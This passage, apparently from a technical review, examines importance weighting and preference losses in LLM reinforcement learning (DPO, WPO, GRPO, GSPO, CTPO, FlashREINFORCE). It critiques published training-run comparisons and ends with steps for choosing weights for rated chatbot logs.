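Ahmadian and colleagues had little need for this correction. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and the reward did not fall when they removed the clipping and then the ratio itself. But the samples came from a recent version of the policy and the responses were short, with average lengths between 17 and 104 tokens for the Llama models on the dialogue dataset, so the result may not carry over to old logs or long reasoning traces.

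### DPO's log-ratio

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses in which a person or a model preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. It is not an importance-weighted method, although its loss contains a ratio for each response.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same regularised objective as PPO for human feedback, with the response as one action. For one prompt, define

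$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective can then be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

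$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The next step assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses have the same prompt. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and writing $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, gives the DPO loss:

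$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is an *implicit reward*. Its log-ratio is a sum over all tokens in the response, so the action is the whole response. To find what multiplies the gradient, look at the update direction:

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

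The multiplier is the model's implied probability that the recorded preference is the wrong way round. The DPO paper reports that leaving it out can make the model degenerate.

This multiplier can move in the opposite direction from an importance weight. In the two-token example, with $\mu$ as the reference model and $\beta=1$, the DPO multiplier for a pair in which "aa" beat "ab" is 0.2, because $\pi$ already favours "aa". The importance weight for the pair is the product of the two whole-response weights, $2.56\times0.64=1.64$. It is above 1 because $\pi$ is more likely than $\mu$ to generate these two responses as a pair.

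The denominators also serve different purposes. An importance weight needs the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses, and any other model's probabilities bias the estimate. In DPO, the denominator comes from the reference model, and changing that model changes $\pi^*$, the policy that training aims for. In practice, the reference model is often the one that wrote the responses. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a research agent, the developers sampled trajectories from an SFT model, built about 21,000 preference pairs from them, and used the same frozen model as the reference. But the DPO paper also covers a dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model, and there the researchers used a reference model that they had fine-tuned on the preferred responses.

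### When DPO needs no importance weight

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists importance sampling as something DPO does not require. This is because DPO predicts, for each pair of responses, the probability that a person prefers the first, and that probability does not depend on which model wrote them. If the policy can match this probability for every pair, it minimises the loss on every pair at once, so changing how often each pair appears does not move the minimum.

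The argument requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can represent $\pi^*$, and that the data cover all responses. Suppose preferences in the two-token example follow the rewards, so people prefer "aa" to any other response 73% of the time and are indifferent among the rest. With $\beta=1$ and $\mu$ as the reference, a fully flexible policy fits these preferences exactly by assigning probability 0.475 to "aa" and 0.175 to each of the others.

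If the policy must use the same probability $p$ of writing "a" at both positions, each extra "a" raises the implicit reward by the same amount, so the implicit reward cannot rank "aa" above "ab" without also ranking "ab" above "bb". The policy therefore cannot fit every preference, and the best fit depends on which pairs are common. Unweighted pairs from $\mu$ give $p=0.619$. Reweighting the pairs at every step to match the current policy gives 0.659, which agrees to three decimals with the best $p$ for the regularised reward.

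The match occurs because, when the reward differences are small, the DPO update on pairs from $\pi$ is approximately $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the gradient of the regularised reward. This relation fails on pairs from another policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the same problem for reward models. They describe it as covariate shift under misspecification, meaning that the data come from the wrong distribution and the model is not flexible enough to compensate.

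Real language models are very flexible, but a finite dataset omits almost all possible responses, and no weight can correct for that. If the data never contain "aa", a fully flexible policy can give it any probability without changing the loss, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the responses in the pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) compares DPO with PPO under different assumptions about which responses the data cover.

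*From r to Q* identifies a related effect. For responses from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0.$$

As $\pi$ moves away from the reference, it must on average make the reference model's responses less likely. If the developer has fine-tuned the reference on the preferred responses, even those become less likely during DPO training. The probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has rated.

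### The token-level reading of DPO

*From r to Q* also derives the DPO loss with each token as an action. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best regularised reward, in the soft sense that includes the KL penalty, that a policy can expect from the text $s$. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the optimal policy. Summing it over the response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the prompt's value, $V^*(x)$. This value is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out just as $Z(x)$ did, and the loss is unchanged.

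In the two-token example with $\beta=1$ and a fully flexible policy, $V^*(x)$ is 0.36. The first "a" of "aa" has a token log-ratio of 0.26 and the second has 0.38, which sum to $1-0.36=0.64$. The actual reward is given only at the end of the response, but the log-ratios divide the credit between the tokens.

*From r to Q* uses a DPO-trained model's token probabilities to score individual words. In one example, the researchers inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, and the model gave the wrong words lower implicit rewards than the rest. They call this evidence qualitative. They also found that searching over five candidate continuations at a time improved win rates by 10–15% on 256 test prompts, but wider searches produced much longer and worse summaries.

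The token-level reading of DPO does not change how it trains. Every token in a pair still shares the same multiplier, and no ratio corrects for the policy that wrote the pair. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) goes further by using DPO to estimate token rewards, assuming that the response's reward is a linear combination of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also describes a variant designed to address DPO's response-level regularisation. The three questions need separate answers for each such variant.

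### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Several other preference losses follow DPO's general approach and also leave out the logging policy. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, summarises how DPO differs from the first two.

- IPO (Identity Policy Optimization) does not presuppose a reward model, and uses a squared error to pull the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.
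- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for a single response, which is the form that Love Reaction records take, and compares its log-ratio with a reference point.
- SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token under $\pi$, so it has no reference model at all.

### Weighted Preference Optimization

DPO gives a pair the same standing whether the current policy would often write such responses or almost never. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, address this by multiplying the loss for each pair by $v(y_w)\,v(y_l)$. In its basic form, $v(y)$ is the response's probability under the current policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$. Because this is tiny for long responses, they take the geometric mean over tokens:

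$$v(y)=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

The program treats these weights as fixed numbers. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by making difficult pairs less likely.

Confident predictions would still get larger weights than uncertain ones, even when $\pi$ wrote both responses. To correct this, the default version divides each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi(v\mid s_t)^2$, the average probability of a token that $\pi$ samples at that point. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a typical long response from $\pi$ then gets a weight of about 0.89, close to the intended 1.

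The weight covers the whole response but omits the logging policy $\mu$. Zhou and colleagues justify this by imagining that the developer samples pairs from $\pi$ and keeps those that occur in the dataset, so that each kept pair appears in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. The weight is correct for a dataset that lists every possible pair once. In a dataset sampled from $\mu$, the pairs that $\mu$ favours already appear more often, and the weight does not correct for this. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that WPO is a correct off-policy correction only if $\mu$ is uniform.

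Suppose the two-token example is reversed, so that the logging policy writes "a" 80% of the time and the target policy writes it 50% of the time. WPO then gives every response the same weight and so makes no correction, whereas the exact weights range from 0.39 for "aa" to 6.25 for "bb".

WPO's advantage is that it runs on data from unknown models. Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose 63,000 pairs came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They report scores on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length, averaged over five runs:

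| Training data and loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| Other models' responses, WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| With the model's own responses added, DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| With the model's own responses added, WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Adding the model's own responses helped far more than reweighting the old pairs did. On MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, WPO's gains on the old pairs were at most 0.04 points out of 10. Ackermann and colleagues say that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but their results table shows a gain in only three of six settings.

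### Correcting the reward model, and current practice

Even when PPO, GRPO and RLOO sample fresh responses, they still depend on old ones through the reward model, which was trained on human comparisons of responses from the SFT model. Policy training then moves the policy towards responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. An importance ratio in the policy gradient does not correct this mismatch.

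Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, with each pair weighted by

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the human's choice cancels, so this is an exact importance weight for the pair, but it has higher variance than the weight for a single response. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token, one plus the variance is 2.7 for one 100-token response, 7.3 for a pair of them, and about 440 million for a pair of 1,000-token responses.

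In their language model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is 20,000 times as likely as $\mu$ to write then counts only about 1% more than a pair both are equally likely to write. They also mixed the two distributions in the denominator, which limits large weights further. Their proof that the reward model converges to the best available one applies to the exact weights, not these flattened ones.

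The method still beat PPO on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. Its win rate was 73.6% with two rounds of reward-model retraining, compared with 62.9% for PPO, as judged by the larger reward model that had also labelled the data. But the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate single-seed comparison, plain PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Most of the gain after one retraining therefore came from the penalty. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 also showed no clear trend, so these results are weak evidence of how much the importance weights contributed.

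Most of the recent preference training described in these papers replaces old pairs instead of weighting them exactly. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes standard DPO, which uses a fixed dataset, from online versions that repeatedly generate new pairs. Ackermann and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example of training with several rounds of sampling and DPO. Weighting is still used, and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), for example, includes WPO among its methods. These cases are too few to establish a standard, and a developer who cannot collect new ratings cannot replace the old pairs.

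The table shows which weighting each method uses. "None" in the third column means the loss has no importance ratio, even if it contains a ratio to the reference model.

| Method | One action | Importance ratio that multiplies the gradient | Denominator | Role of the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for human feedback | Token | Token ratio, clipped | Old policy | Penalty in the reward |
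| GRPO, usual formula | Token | Token ratio, clipped | Old policy | Penalty in the loss, if used |
| GRPO as written for DeepSeek-V3 | Whole response | Whole-response weight, clipped | Old policy | Penalty in the loss |
| RLOO | Whole response | None | None; assumes fresh samples | Penalty in the reward |
| DPO | Whole response, in pairs | None | None | Part of the implicit reward |
| IPO | Whole response, in pairs | None | None | Part of the log-ratio |
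| KTO | Whole response | None | None | Part of the log-ratio |
| SimPO | Whole response, in pairs | None | None | None |
| WPO | Whole response, in pairs | None; uses length-normalised probabilities under π | No logging policy | Part of the implicit reward |
| Corrected reward model | Whole response, in pairs | Product of two whole-response weights, flattened, on the reward model's gradient | SFT model that wrote the pairs, mixed with the current policy | Penalty in the policy's reward, updated each round |

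## What training runs comparing the weightings found

The error bounds in the earlier sections describe worst cases, so they cannot show which weighting fails in practice. Several research groups have compared the weightings in training runs, almost always on tasks where a program checks the result, such as maths problems. Their main concern is *collapse*, in which a model improves for hundreds of updates, then loses much of its accuracy and often cannot recover it.

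### Engine mismatch on its own

Four collapsed training runs at ByteDance led Liu, Li and colleagues to propose response masking. The runs used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base. At each step the researchers sampled 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, and used them for either one update or four. The size of the gradient jumped before each collapse, and the usual fixes did not help.

The four failed runs give reason to suspect engine mismatch but cannot isolate its effect. The researchers have since revised their post, and they explain in a notice on the original that the new version limits its claims to the runs that support them and corrects several derivations and readings of figures. Li and Liu prefer truncated whole-response weights because of a bias–variance calculation, so the four collapses are not evidence for that preference.

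*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the missing control by introducing VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the training program's token probabilities exactly. Training the same model once with VeXact and once with the standard engine vLLM isolates the effect of the mismatch.

The first runs used plain REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280. Its average training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same set-up reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with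 VeXact.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested whether a token ratio can prevent this collapse, using a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with 4,096 maths problems and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They ran the inference engine at 8-bit precision and the training program at 16-bit to make the mismatch large. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, sampling 32 responses to each.

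In the first set of runs, the model was updated once on each batch of 1,024 responses. Each batch came from the current model, so the token ratio corrected only for the mismatch between the training and inference engines. The basic method, MiniRL, multiplies each token's gradient by this ratio, capped at 5, and does not divide by response length. It gave the best accuracy and the most stable training. Without the ratio, training collapsed quickly and the model's outputs became much less varied. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered accuracy.

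Zheng, Lin and colleagues also tried replaying the inference engine's choice of experts during the update. This reduced the measured mismatch but did not improve accuracy, and the run without the ratio still failed. An earlier paper had reported gains from the same technique. They suggest that its runs, of at most 180 steps, were too short to reveal the problem, and that its 16-bit inference was a less demanding test.

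The paper concludes that only objectives that preserve the first-order approximation improve stability and performance. This claim is too strong for stability, because the length-normalised run broke the approximation but remained stable. The experiments also do not compare token-level with whole-response weighting, because every run used either token ratios or no ratios. The paper reports one run per setting, probably because each update takes five to six GPU hours, or 5,000 to 6,000 for a run of 1,000 updates.

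### Where the correction enters the formula

The VeXact experiments with GRPO show that correct probabilities in the denominator of the importance weight are not always enough. The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and each batch split into four updates.

| Source of the old policy's probabilities | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, identical to the training program | Stays near 0.93 |
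| Training program, recomputed after sampling with vLLM | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then drops to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, recorded during sampling | Falls to about 0.4 |

The last row uses the correct denominator for PPO's token ratio, yet training still degrades. According to the researchers, this happens because the gradient improves the training program's version of the model, and some of that improvement does not carry over to the version that generates text. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage. They report no such cases with VeXact, which is surprising because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one token can easily disturb another.

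These results seem to conflict with the success of MiniRL, which also divides by the inference engine's probabilities. Clipping may explain the difference. MiniRL multiplies by the full ratio but decides whether to clip using only the part due to policy staleness. The failed vLLM run used the full ratio for both, so a numerical difference between the engines could remove a token's gradient. The models and the number of updates also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

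The VeXact researchers then looked for a correction that would bring vLLM close to the exact engine. The best combination capped each token's engine ratio at 2 and dropped whole responses with too much total engine mismatch. Its reward curve closely followed VeXact's, which suggests that token-level and response-level rules can complement each other. For choosing which responses to drop, measuring engine mismatch alone worked better than including staleness as well.

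The published threshold needs checking before anyone copies it. The formula adds up $r-1-\log r$ over all tokens, where $r$ is the engine ratio, and drops the response if the sum exceeds 0.001. A single token with a ratio of 1.05 contributes 0.0012, which is enough to drop the response. Applied literally, the rule would probably drop most long responses, so the code may average over tokens instead.

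To check the basic finding, the researchers repeated the GRPO comparison on Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds and added tests with a Llama model and a second maths dataset. VeXact was more stable each time. This is the most replicated result in this section.

It may take both engine mismatch and large updates to cause a collapse. According to a post about *Beyond Precision*, gradient noise and mismatch grow together during training. *Beyond Precision* proposes a learning-rate schedule as the remedy because it finds that smaller updates suppress the mismatch. This is compatible with the VeXact results, since removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse at a fixed learning rate, and smaller steps can prevent one while some mismatch remains. The role of update size also complicates comparisons of weightings, because a rule that drops many responses or caps many ratios can make the updates smaller,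 which could improve stability even if the rule is a poor correction.

### Reusing a batch for several updates

When a batch is used for several updates, every update after the first trains on responses sampled from an older version of the policy. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the effect by sampling enough responses for two, four or eight updates at a time, with 1,024 responses per update. With two or four updates, training collapsed early unless they used both PPO-style clipping and Routing Replay.

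The better version of Routing Replay depended on how many times each batch was reused. With two updates per batch, replaying the training program's choice of experts worked best. With four or eight, replaying the inference engine's choice worked best, and with heavy reuse the other version could not keep training stable. The proposed explanation is that replaying the engine's choice adds bias, which is worth accepting only when staleness is large. Once training was stable, all of these schedules reached similar peak accuracy, so reusing batches saved time but did not produce a better model.

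GRPO multiplies the gradient by the token ratio and also uses the ratio to decide which tokens to clip. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these two uses separately in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle for 300 steps, with two updates per batch. Removing only the multiplier barely affected stability and slightly slowed improvement, while removing only the clipping made training unstable.

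They found that the multiplier was also unnecessary in GSPO and in two variants of GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. The result for clipping was less consistent, since Dr. GRPO remained stable without it for all 300 steps. The GSPO finding agrees with the experiment on a larger model in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*.

This result is compatible with the collapse that Zheng, Lin and colleagues saw when they removed the ratio, because the two groups removed different corrections. Zhang, Kim and colleagues used a standard set-up in which the training program recomputes the old policy's probabilities, so their ratio measured only the change from one previous update. Zheng, Lin and colleagues removed the correction for an 8-bit inference engine. Training can therefore do without a small correction for staleness and still need a large one for the engine. Zhang, Kim and colleagues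 expect the multiplier to matter more as samples get older.

In their other main result, GRPO with only one update per batch improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. They attribute the collapse to the lack of clipping, because the recomputed ratio is then always exactly 1 and clipping never takes effect. But MiniRL was most stable with one update per batch and no active clipping, and REINFORCE with VeXact was stable under the same conditions. Both set-ups dealt with engine mismatch, while the Countdown runs did not correct for it. Uncorrected mismatch could therefore have caused the collapse, although the smaller model and different task could also matter.

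Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose a rule that uses no ratios and drops every response to which the current model assigns an average token probability above about 0.86. On four maths benchmarks, the average score was 26.0 compared with GRPO's 25.5 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 34.0 compared with 33.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training was about 18% faster because the program no longer had to recompute old probabilities. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to a collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit depended on which responses the rule dropped.

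### GSPO and CTPO against GRPO

The best-known claim for response-level weighting is that GSPO trains better than GRPO. Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared the two on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. They report that, for the same amount of computation, GSPO had higher training reward and better scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. They show these results as learning curves, without repeated runs.

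The two runs also differed in the unit and range of clipping, and only GRPO used Routing Replay. The researchers tuned GRPO's clipping range carefully, so the comparison of the two complete methods is fairer. However, the comparison does not show that the length-normalised ratio caused the improvement, and the experiments that removed GSPO's multiplier suggest it did not.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared CTPO's prefix weights with both methods on dense models, so expert routing can't explain any differences in the results. They trained the models on about 40,000 maths problems and let them run Python code over up to five turns, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response. Each update step used 512 prompts with eight responses each. The table shows percentage accuracy on recent competitions, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

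| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 43.0 | 44.1 | 53.1 | 32.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | 49.2 | 47.6 | 56.8 | 37.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, CTPO | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.7 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 55.3 | 49.8 | 61.9 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSPO | 56.4 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, CTPO with fixed clipping | 55.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 47.1 | 55.7 |
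| Qwen3-14B, CTPO with widening clipping | 65.0 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 |

CTPO has the highest average for both models, but on the larger model almost all of its advantage over GSPO comes from letting the clipping range widen along the response. With a fixed range, prefix weights score 55.7 on that model, nearly the same as GSPO's 55.5.

That advantage also depends heavily on one competition. Widening the range adds 9.5 points on AIME 2025 but an average of only about 1 point on the other three. An AIME has 30 problems, so 32 responses to each give 960 answers and a sampling error of at most 1.6 points. A 9.5-point difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling the answers. It could still be due to chance variation between training runs, because Zhang, Ye and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds.

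### Long agent tasks

If response-level weighting were always better for long responses, agent training should be where it wins. An agent may call tools for many turns, and asynchronous training makes its data several updates old. In FlashREINFORCE, Hu and colleagues nevertheless multiply by token ratios, dividing by the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. They use the whole response only for a mask, which they call a gate. For each sampled token, with probability $p$ under $\mu$ and $q$ under $\pi$, they compute

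$$d=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and drop the response if the average of $d$ exceeds a threshold.

The gate was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 1,460 maths problems, with data about four updates old and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 32.2% with the gate and 30.6% without it after about 5,000 updates, and 33.7% and 30.6% after about 5,900. The gated run led at all seven evaluations after update 5,000, but these evaluations are not independent because they all compare the same two runs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with data about eight updates old, the set-ups with and without the gate had similar accuracy at update 1,000, between 64.0% and 66.5% on three benchmarks.

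A second experiment masked single tokens instead of whole responses, keeping the same threshold of 0.001. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the response mask was stable for 2,160 steps. With the token mask, accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition reached 51.9% but fell to 26.3% by step 1,237, while the average reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Hu and colleagues explain that masking one token does not correct the text that follows it.

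But the two masks are not equally strict at the same threshold. If a token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, $d$ is 0.00125, so the token mask removes it. The response mask would keep it if most of the other tokens had barely changed. The token mask therefore removes the tokens that the model is changing, even in responses that the response mask accepts. A fairer test would choose the thresholds so that both masks removed the same share of tokens.

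Hu and colleagues also tried a mask on the length-normalised ratio, with limits of 0.999 and 1.001. It dropped up to 99% of the data and training collapsed. Two differences could explain why this happened even though GSPO uses a narrower range. GSPO's rule acts on only one side of the range for each response. Its ratio also usually compares two recent versions of the model in the same program, whereas the ratio in FlashREINFORCE includes engine mismatch and staleness from several updates.

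Token ratios did seem to matter on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. With both the ratios and the gate, the agent completed 81.0% of tasks in familiar rooms and 77.6% in new ones after 40 steps. Without either, it completed 35.0% and 27.6%. Hu and colleagues removed both at once, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the difference.

Hu and colleagues' findings on response length conflict with those of Zheng, Lin and colleagues. Hu and colleagues continued one tool-use run from step 900 in two ways. Training remained stable when each response had equal influence. When each token had equal influence, as in MiniRL, average length grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates and 45.3% of responses hit the length limit.

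The difference in baselines may explain these results. MiniRL samples 16 responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward, while FlashREINFORCE samples one response per prompt and subtracts the average over the whole batch. If hard prompts produce long failures, the batch average gives many tokens a negative advantage, and those failures dominate the update when each token has equal influence. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so the positive and negative terms roughly balance when several are sampled. Whether to divide by length may therefore depend on the baseline, although dividing by length still changes the objective.

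### What the comparisons leave mixed together

The next table shows how many things differed in each comparison. A result is easier to interpret when only one thing differed, even if the experiment was small.

| Source | Comparison | What differs | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Liu and colleagues | GSPO and GRPO | Unit of the ratio, unit and range of clipping, Routing Replay | Learning curves for one model |
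| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | CTPO and GSPO | Unit of the ratio, unit and range of clipping | One set of scores for each of two models |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | CTPO with fixed and widening limits | Clipping range | One set of scores for one model |
| Zheng, Lin and colleagues | MiniRL with and without token ratios | Correction for engine mismatch | One curve for each setting |
| Zheng, Lin and colleagues | MiniRL with and without division by length | Influence of long responses | One curve for each setting |
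| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* | VeXact and vLLM | Engine mismatch, including any effect on expert routing | Three seeds for GRPO, plus a second model family and dataset |
| Zhang, Kim and colleagues | GRPO with and without the multiplier | Multiplication by the staleness ratio | One model on Countdown, with similar results for three related methods |
| Hu and colleagues | Response and token masks | Unit of masking, and in effect its strictness | One result for each mask |

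None of these comparisons changes only the unit of the importance ratio, so they provide very little evidence that one unit produces better models than another. The closest is CTPO with fixed clipping, which scored about the same as GSPO but used different clipping ranges. The results do provide good evidence that engine mismatch can destabilise training, and reasonable evidence that limiting updates matters more than multiplying by a small staleness correction.

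### From checked answers to user ratings

None of these experiments used ratings from individual users as the reward. The findings on engine mismatch are the most likely to carry over to training on such ratings, because the inference engine and training program assign different probabilities to a response whatever reward it later gets. The accuracy differences between methods are less likely to carry over.

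First, user ratings are noisy, unlike a maths checker's rewards. Suppose 12% of users give a Love Reaction to a better kind of response and 8% give one to a worse kind. A developer needs about 450 ratings of each kind before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If weighting reduces the effective sample size to 37%, as it did for 100 tokens in the earlier example, the developer needs about 1,200. Large weights also multiply the noise, so high-variance weights probably look better in tests with a noiseless checker than they would with user ratings.

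Second, all the training runs kept sampling new responses. In most of them, the data were at most a few updates old, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues made at most 16 updates per batch. The finding that GRPO works without its multiplier is therefore weak evidence about training on a fixed chat log.

Third, most of these methods compare several responses to the same prompt, while a chat log often has only one. FlashREINFORCE is the closest match to a chat log because it also uses one response per prompt, but its data were recent and its rewards came from automatic checks.

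Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment removing PPO's ratio and clipping is closer to human feedback. But its rewards came from a model trained on human preferences, which gives a response the same score every time and so doesn't capture disagreement between users. The experiment also didn't test any weighting on a fixed log of user ratings.

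## Choosing a weighting for rated chatbot logs and checking it

A developer with a log of rated responses can make most of this decision before any training, because the token probabilities show how much usable data each weighting would leave. The steps, in order, are:

1. State whether the aim is to evaluate the target policy π or to train it.
2. Find which tokens the rating covers.
3. Confirm that the log holds the logging policy μ's probability for every token.
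4. Add up the log token ratios in each response.
5. Look at how these sums spread out at different response lengths.
6. Choose the weighting.
7. Test it.

### Before computing any weights

To evaluate π, the developer needs the whole-response weight, because no average of single-token ratios estimates π's average rating. For training, the developer has more choice of weighting while π is close to μ, but has to recompute the weights as π moves away from μ.

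A Love Reaction applies to one reply, so when π takes over an existing conversation, the weight covers only that reply. But if a score applies to the whole conversation, the weight must cover every turn.

If the log lacks token probabilities but the old model still exists, the developer can recompute them. Hu and colleagues warn that this may not recover the probabilities used in sampling, because the program that recomputes them can differ from the one that generated the responses. To measure the discrepancy, the developer can generate a few hundred responses with the deployed software, record the probabilities during sampling and then recompute them. If the log-probability of a whole response typically changes by 0.5, the whole-response weights are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

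Chat logs often span several model versions. The simplest correct denominator is the probability under the version that wrote the response. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, discuss an alternative called the *balance heuristic*, which divides by a mixture of all the versions:

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mu_j(y\mid x)},$$

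where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the log that version $j$ wrote. Suppose versions A and B each wrote half, and compared with A, a response is nine times as likely under B and ten times as likely under π. With separate denominators, its weight is 10 if A wrote it and 1.1 if B did. With the mixture it is $10/(0.5+4.5)=2$ either way, so the largest weights shrink without adding bias. The developer must score every response with every version, and multiply each version's token probabilities before averaging across versions. The versions should also have received similar prompts.

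### The spread of the log-ratios

For response $i$, the log of the whole-response weight is

$$\ell_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big[\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})-\log\mu(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\big].$$

The developer should sort the responses into length bands and find the standard deviation $s$ of $\ell_i$ in each. If the log weights are roughly normal and the weights in a band average to 1, the mean of $\ell_i$ is about $-s^2/2$ and the effective sample size is about $e^{-s^2}$ times the number of responses in the band. Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.53 at 300 tokens in a training run, which would give an effective sample size of 76% of the responses.

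This estimate is a useful check on the effective sample size calculated directly from the weights. The direct calculation misses large weights that happen not to be in the log, while $s$ depends mostly on ordinary responses. If the direct figure is much higher than $e^{-s^2}$, the log is probably missing some large weights.

### A log of 10,000 responses

This example uses 10,000 rated responses of 300 tokens each, with a true reaction rate of 10% under both models. It assumes that the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the same after every prefix and that the token ratios are independent. The variance formula for whole-response weights then gives an effective sample size of $10{,}000/(1+\chi^2)^{300}$.

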